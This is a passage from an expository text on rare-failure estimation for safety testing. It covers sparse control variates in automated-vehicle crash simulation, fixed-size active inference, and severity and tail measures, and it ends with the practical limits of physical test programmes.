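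**Sparse control variates for automated vehicles.** *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies both ideas to rare crashes. In its scenarios, an automated vehicle drives in the right lane while a second car follows a third in the left lane. The second car may cut in at any moment, and the automated vehicle may hit it from behind. A scenario lasts up to 20 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, and takes more than 1,400 numbers to describe.

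Importance sampling on so many quantities at once tends to fail, so the researchers altered the other cars' behaviour only at critical moments and left the rest of the traffic natural. To find those moments, they multiplied how often human drivers make a manoeuvre by the chance that it would lead to a crash. They treated the vehicle under test as a black box, so they estimated that chance with three simple driver models. Each model gives its own sampling distribution $q_j$, and they drew the tests from a mixture of the three, $q_\alpha$.

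The control variates in this study come from the sampling distributions. Under the mixture, the ratio $q_j(x)/q_\alpha(x)$ averages exactly 1, because $q_j$ is a probability distribution. The researchers can therefore use $q_j/q_\alpha - 1$ as a control variate with a known mean of zero, without any simulation-only runs. They cite a theorem by Owen and Zhou that, with the best coefficients, the mixture is at least as precise as any one of its distributions would be if the evaluator used only that distribution's share of the tests. One good driver model is therefore enough to limit how much the bad ones reduce precision.

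The difficulty is the number of combinations. With ten driver models and a choice at each of 100 time steps, there would be about $10^{102}$ control variates. Yang and colleagues made the problem manageable in three steps:

1. They built control variates only from the critical moments, which makes them *sparse*.
2. They sorted the completed tests into strata by the number of critical moments, because a test with three of them has different control variates from a test with five.
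3. Within each stratum, they regressed the weighted results on the control variates, then added up the corrected averages according to each stratum's share of the tests.

They counted how many tests each method needed before the 90% interval extended no more than 30% of the crash rate to each side.

| Method | Tests needed, one run | Tests needed, average of 200 reshuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Natural traffic | 121 million | 120 million |
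| Importance sampling | 6.76 million | 8.71 million |
| Importance sampling with sparse control variates | 592,000 | 1.29 million |

The control variates cut the number of tests by a factor of 6.8 on average, which is a more reliable figure than the 11.4 from the single run. Across twelve settings of the vehicle's driving model, the mean factor was 10.1. The factor was lowest when the vehicle under test was identical to one of the three driver models, because importance sampling already worked well in that case.

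The target was a simulated vehicle that followed a standard car-following formula, so these results don't show how well the method would predict real crashes. Even the improved method needs 1.29 million tests, which is too many for a physical programme. At one test a minute, day and night, they would take about two and a half years.

### Choosing tests by predicted uncertainty

*Active inference* gives every candidate scenario its own chance of a real test, instead of sorting scenarios into groups. Zrnic and Candès proposed it in 2024, and Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, develop it further. The evaluator has $N$ candidate scenarios and a prediction $f(x_i)$ for each. If $a_i$ is the chance of testing scenario $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 for the tested scenarios and 0 for the others, the estimate is

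$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x_i) + \frac{s_i}{a_i}\big(Y_i - f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

This is the residual correction with weights. The best plan makes $a_i$ proportional to the typical size of the residual, so most real tests go where the prediction is least reliable. If $f$ is a correct failure probability, that size is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. A flagged scenario in the 10,000-test example should then be about 14 times as likely to get a real test as an unflagged one, which matches the earlier division.

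In several of their experiments, Skalnes and Oberst instead made $a_i$ proportional to $f$ or $1-f$, whichever is smaller. That works reasonably well when the probabilities are moderate, but for rare failures it is no better than random testing. In the example, a flagged scenario is then 196 times as likely to get a test as an unflagged one, so about 8,000 of the 10,000 tests go to flagged scenarios, and the variance is the same as with random testing. Whenever the predicted probabilities are small and correct, testing in proportion to them gives this same variance, $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, so an evaluator of rare failures should use the square root instead.

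In earlier versions of active inference, an independent toss of a biased coin decides whether each scenario is tested, so the number of tests is random. An evaluator who plans 200 tests might run anywhere from about 170 to 230, which is awkward when a laboratory has booked a fixed number of hours. The random number of tests also adds variance if the predictions are biased, because every extra test adds another residual whose average isn't zero. Skalnes and Oberst fix the number of tests with *conditional Poisson sampling*. In effect, they adjust the coins so that each scenario keeps its intended chance of a test, then toss all the coins again and again until exactly the planned number come up heads.

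They prove that this never increases the variance in large samples. In an artificial example with a biased predictor, it reduced the typical error by 30%, but with nearly unbiased predictors it made almost no difference.

The comparison with random selection matters more for deciding whether to choose tests actively at all. It averages over budgets of 100 to 1,000 labels and 5,000 repetitions, and uses predictions in both cases.

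| Quantity | Bias of the predictor | Change in typical error from active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Average income in four US states | 8% to 29% too high | 15% lower |
| Approval of Biden, original predictor | 1% too low | 9% lower |
| Approval of Trump, original predictor | 2% too low | 10% lower |
| Approval of Trump, distorted predictor | 115% too high | 86% higher |

Reducing the error by 15% is equivalent to having about 38% more labels. In the last row, the researchers deliberately shifted the predictor until it predicted average approval of 65% instead of the true 30%. The labels then went to the wrong people, and the typical error was nearly twice that of random selection. When the main predictor is badly biased, Skalnes and Oberst recommend selecting cases at random or using a separate predictor to choose them.

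The outcomes in these experiments were existing survey answers and census records, so the researchers only had to hide them and reveal the selected ones. None of these outcomes was a rare event. The theory also assumes that every case's chance of selection stays above a fixed minimum as the sample grows. Even if this holds, a handful of failures among scenarios that are unlikely to be tested will make the interval unreliable, as in the stratified example.

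Active inference differs from *active learning*, which Chaudhuri and Willcox describe as a third use of models that take little compute. In active learning, a statistical model predicts the outcome everywhere, and the evaluator tests next where a result would most reduce uncertainty about the boundary between success and failure. This can locate the boundary with few tests, but the estimated failure rate then comes from the statistical model, and the tests can't be used to correct that estimate because they aren't a random sample. Some versions add importance sampling at the end to estimate the failure probability.

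### Measuring how close a test came to failure

A pass-or-fail result is the same for a car that stops two centimetres from a pedestrian as for one that stops ten metres away. With a continuous *severity measure*, such as the smallest gap or the greatest force, every test provides some information even when none of them fails.

Suppose a robot arm works near people, and its builders record the force of each contact with an instrumented dummy. The force exceeds 50 newtons in 1% of tests. In those tests, the excess follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 newtons, so forces become about 2.7 times as rare with each further 20 newtons. The builders count any force above 150 newtons as an injury.

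| Measure | What it describes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | How often the force exceeds 150 newtons | 0.007% |
| *Conditional value-at-risk* | The average force in the worst 1% of tests | 70 newtons |
| *Buffered probability of failure* | The share of worst tests whose average force is exactly 150 newtons | 0.018% |

Chaudhuri and Willcox explain that the second and third measures account for how bad the outcomes are as well as how often they occur. The buffered probability is usually at least as large as the ordinary one, so using it is more cautious.

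In 10,000 tests, about 100 will exceed 50 newtons, so the evaluator can estimate the conditional value-at-risk directly, with a standard error of about 3 newtons. The buffered probability still depends on the worst 0.018% of tests, or about two tests. Using a severity measure makes estimation easier only if the evaluator accepts one that depends on less extreme results.

A simulator can help with that question as a control variate, but the relevant correlation is again narrow. For the conditional value-at-risk, Chaudhuri and Willcox require the real and simulated excesses above the threshold to rise and fall together.

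**Extrapolating from near misses.** To estimate the probability of injury from near misses, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the tail of the force distribution. If the tail is exponential, the force measurements give the probability of exceeding 150 newtons with a standard error of about 50% of its value, compared with about 120% from counting injuries. Counting injuries would take nearly six times as many tests to reach the same precision.

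The result depends heavily on this assumption, though. Extreme-value statistics includes a family of heavier tails with the same share of tests above 50 newtons and the same average excess. Under one moderately heavier tail from this family, forces above 150 newtons are three times as common, and forces above 250 newtons are about 60 times as common. An evaluator with 1,000 tests would have only about ten results above 50 newtons and could hardly tell the two tails apart.

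Near misses, like simulated failures, can predict real failures only if they have the same causes. Contacts caused by the arm moving a little too fast won't predict the injury that happens when the camera fails to detect a person and the arm doesn't slow down at all.

### What a real test programme can carry out

These methods assume that the evaluator can choose a scenario and then get its real outcome. Peherstorfer and colleagues noted in 2018 that the methods in their survey had all been developed for computer models, and that many might be extended to experimental data. Whether they can be depends mainly on who controls the scenario.

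| Method | What the evaluator must be able to do | Evidence in the studies above | Most suitable real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tests on flagged scenarios | Set up or retrieve a random selection from each group | Worked example only | Robot laboratories, recorded cases |
| Multifidelity importance sampling | Set up any scenario drawn and calculate its natural probability | Computer models | Tests with a few controllable settings |
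| Sparse control variates | Control other road users and know how often people drive that way | Simulated vehicle | Possibly test tracks, with far fewer tests |
| Active inference | Describe every candidate before choosing | Existing survey and census records | Human grading of recorded cases |
| Severity measures | Fit suitable sensors | Computer models | Most physical tests |

Real tests are easiest to direct towards rare failures when the cases are already recorded, because the evaluator only has to choose which ones to examine. If a language model has already written 100,000 answers and an automated judge has flagged 2% of them, the evaluator can choose which ones human graders read. The same applies to recorded drives when the expensive measurement is an expert's review of what happened.

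A robot laboratory can usually reproduce the table arrangements that a simulator flags, if it owns the objects. Stratifying scenarios by whether the simulator flags them suits this work better than full importance sampling, because it requires only the share of scenarios that are flagged. Importance sampling requires the natural probability of each scenario, and nobody knows how likely a kitchen table is to hold those particular cups in those positions. Small errors in placing a cup also matter less with stratification, because the weight depends only on which group the arrangement belongs to.

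On public roads, a team can choose the route, hour and weather and stratify its tests by them, but it can't control the traffic or arrange for a child to run out from behind a van. Sorting the completed drives by whether the simulator flagged them doesn't help much, because a random set of drives contains few flagged scenes. The team can stage those scenes on a test track with dummies and remotely driven cars, but the outcome on the track is a proxy for the outcome on the road, and measuring how closely the two agree requires drives on real roads.

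Leaving out scenarios that are too dangerous to stage can also bias the estimate. Suppose that 30% of the flagged scenarios in the 10,000-test example are too dangerous to set up, and that the robot would fail in 8% of those, twice the average for flagged scenarios. The failure rate among the other flagged scenarios would then be 2.3%. An evaluator who applied that rate to all flagged scenarios would estimate an overall failure rate of 0.066% instead of 0.1%. It is safer to report the rate for the scenarios that the team could stage, and to state separately what share of the target distribution the team left out.
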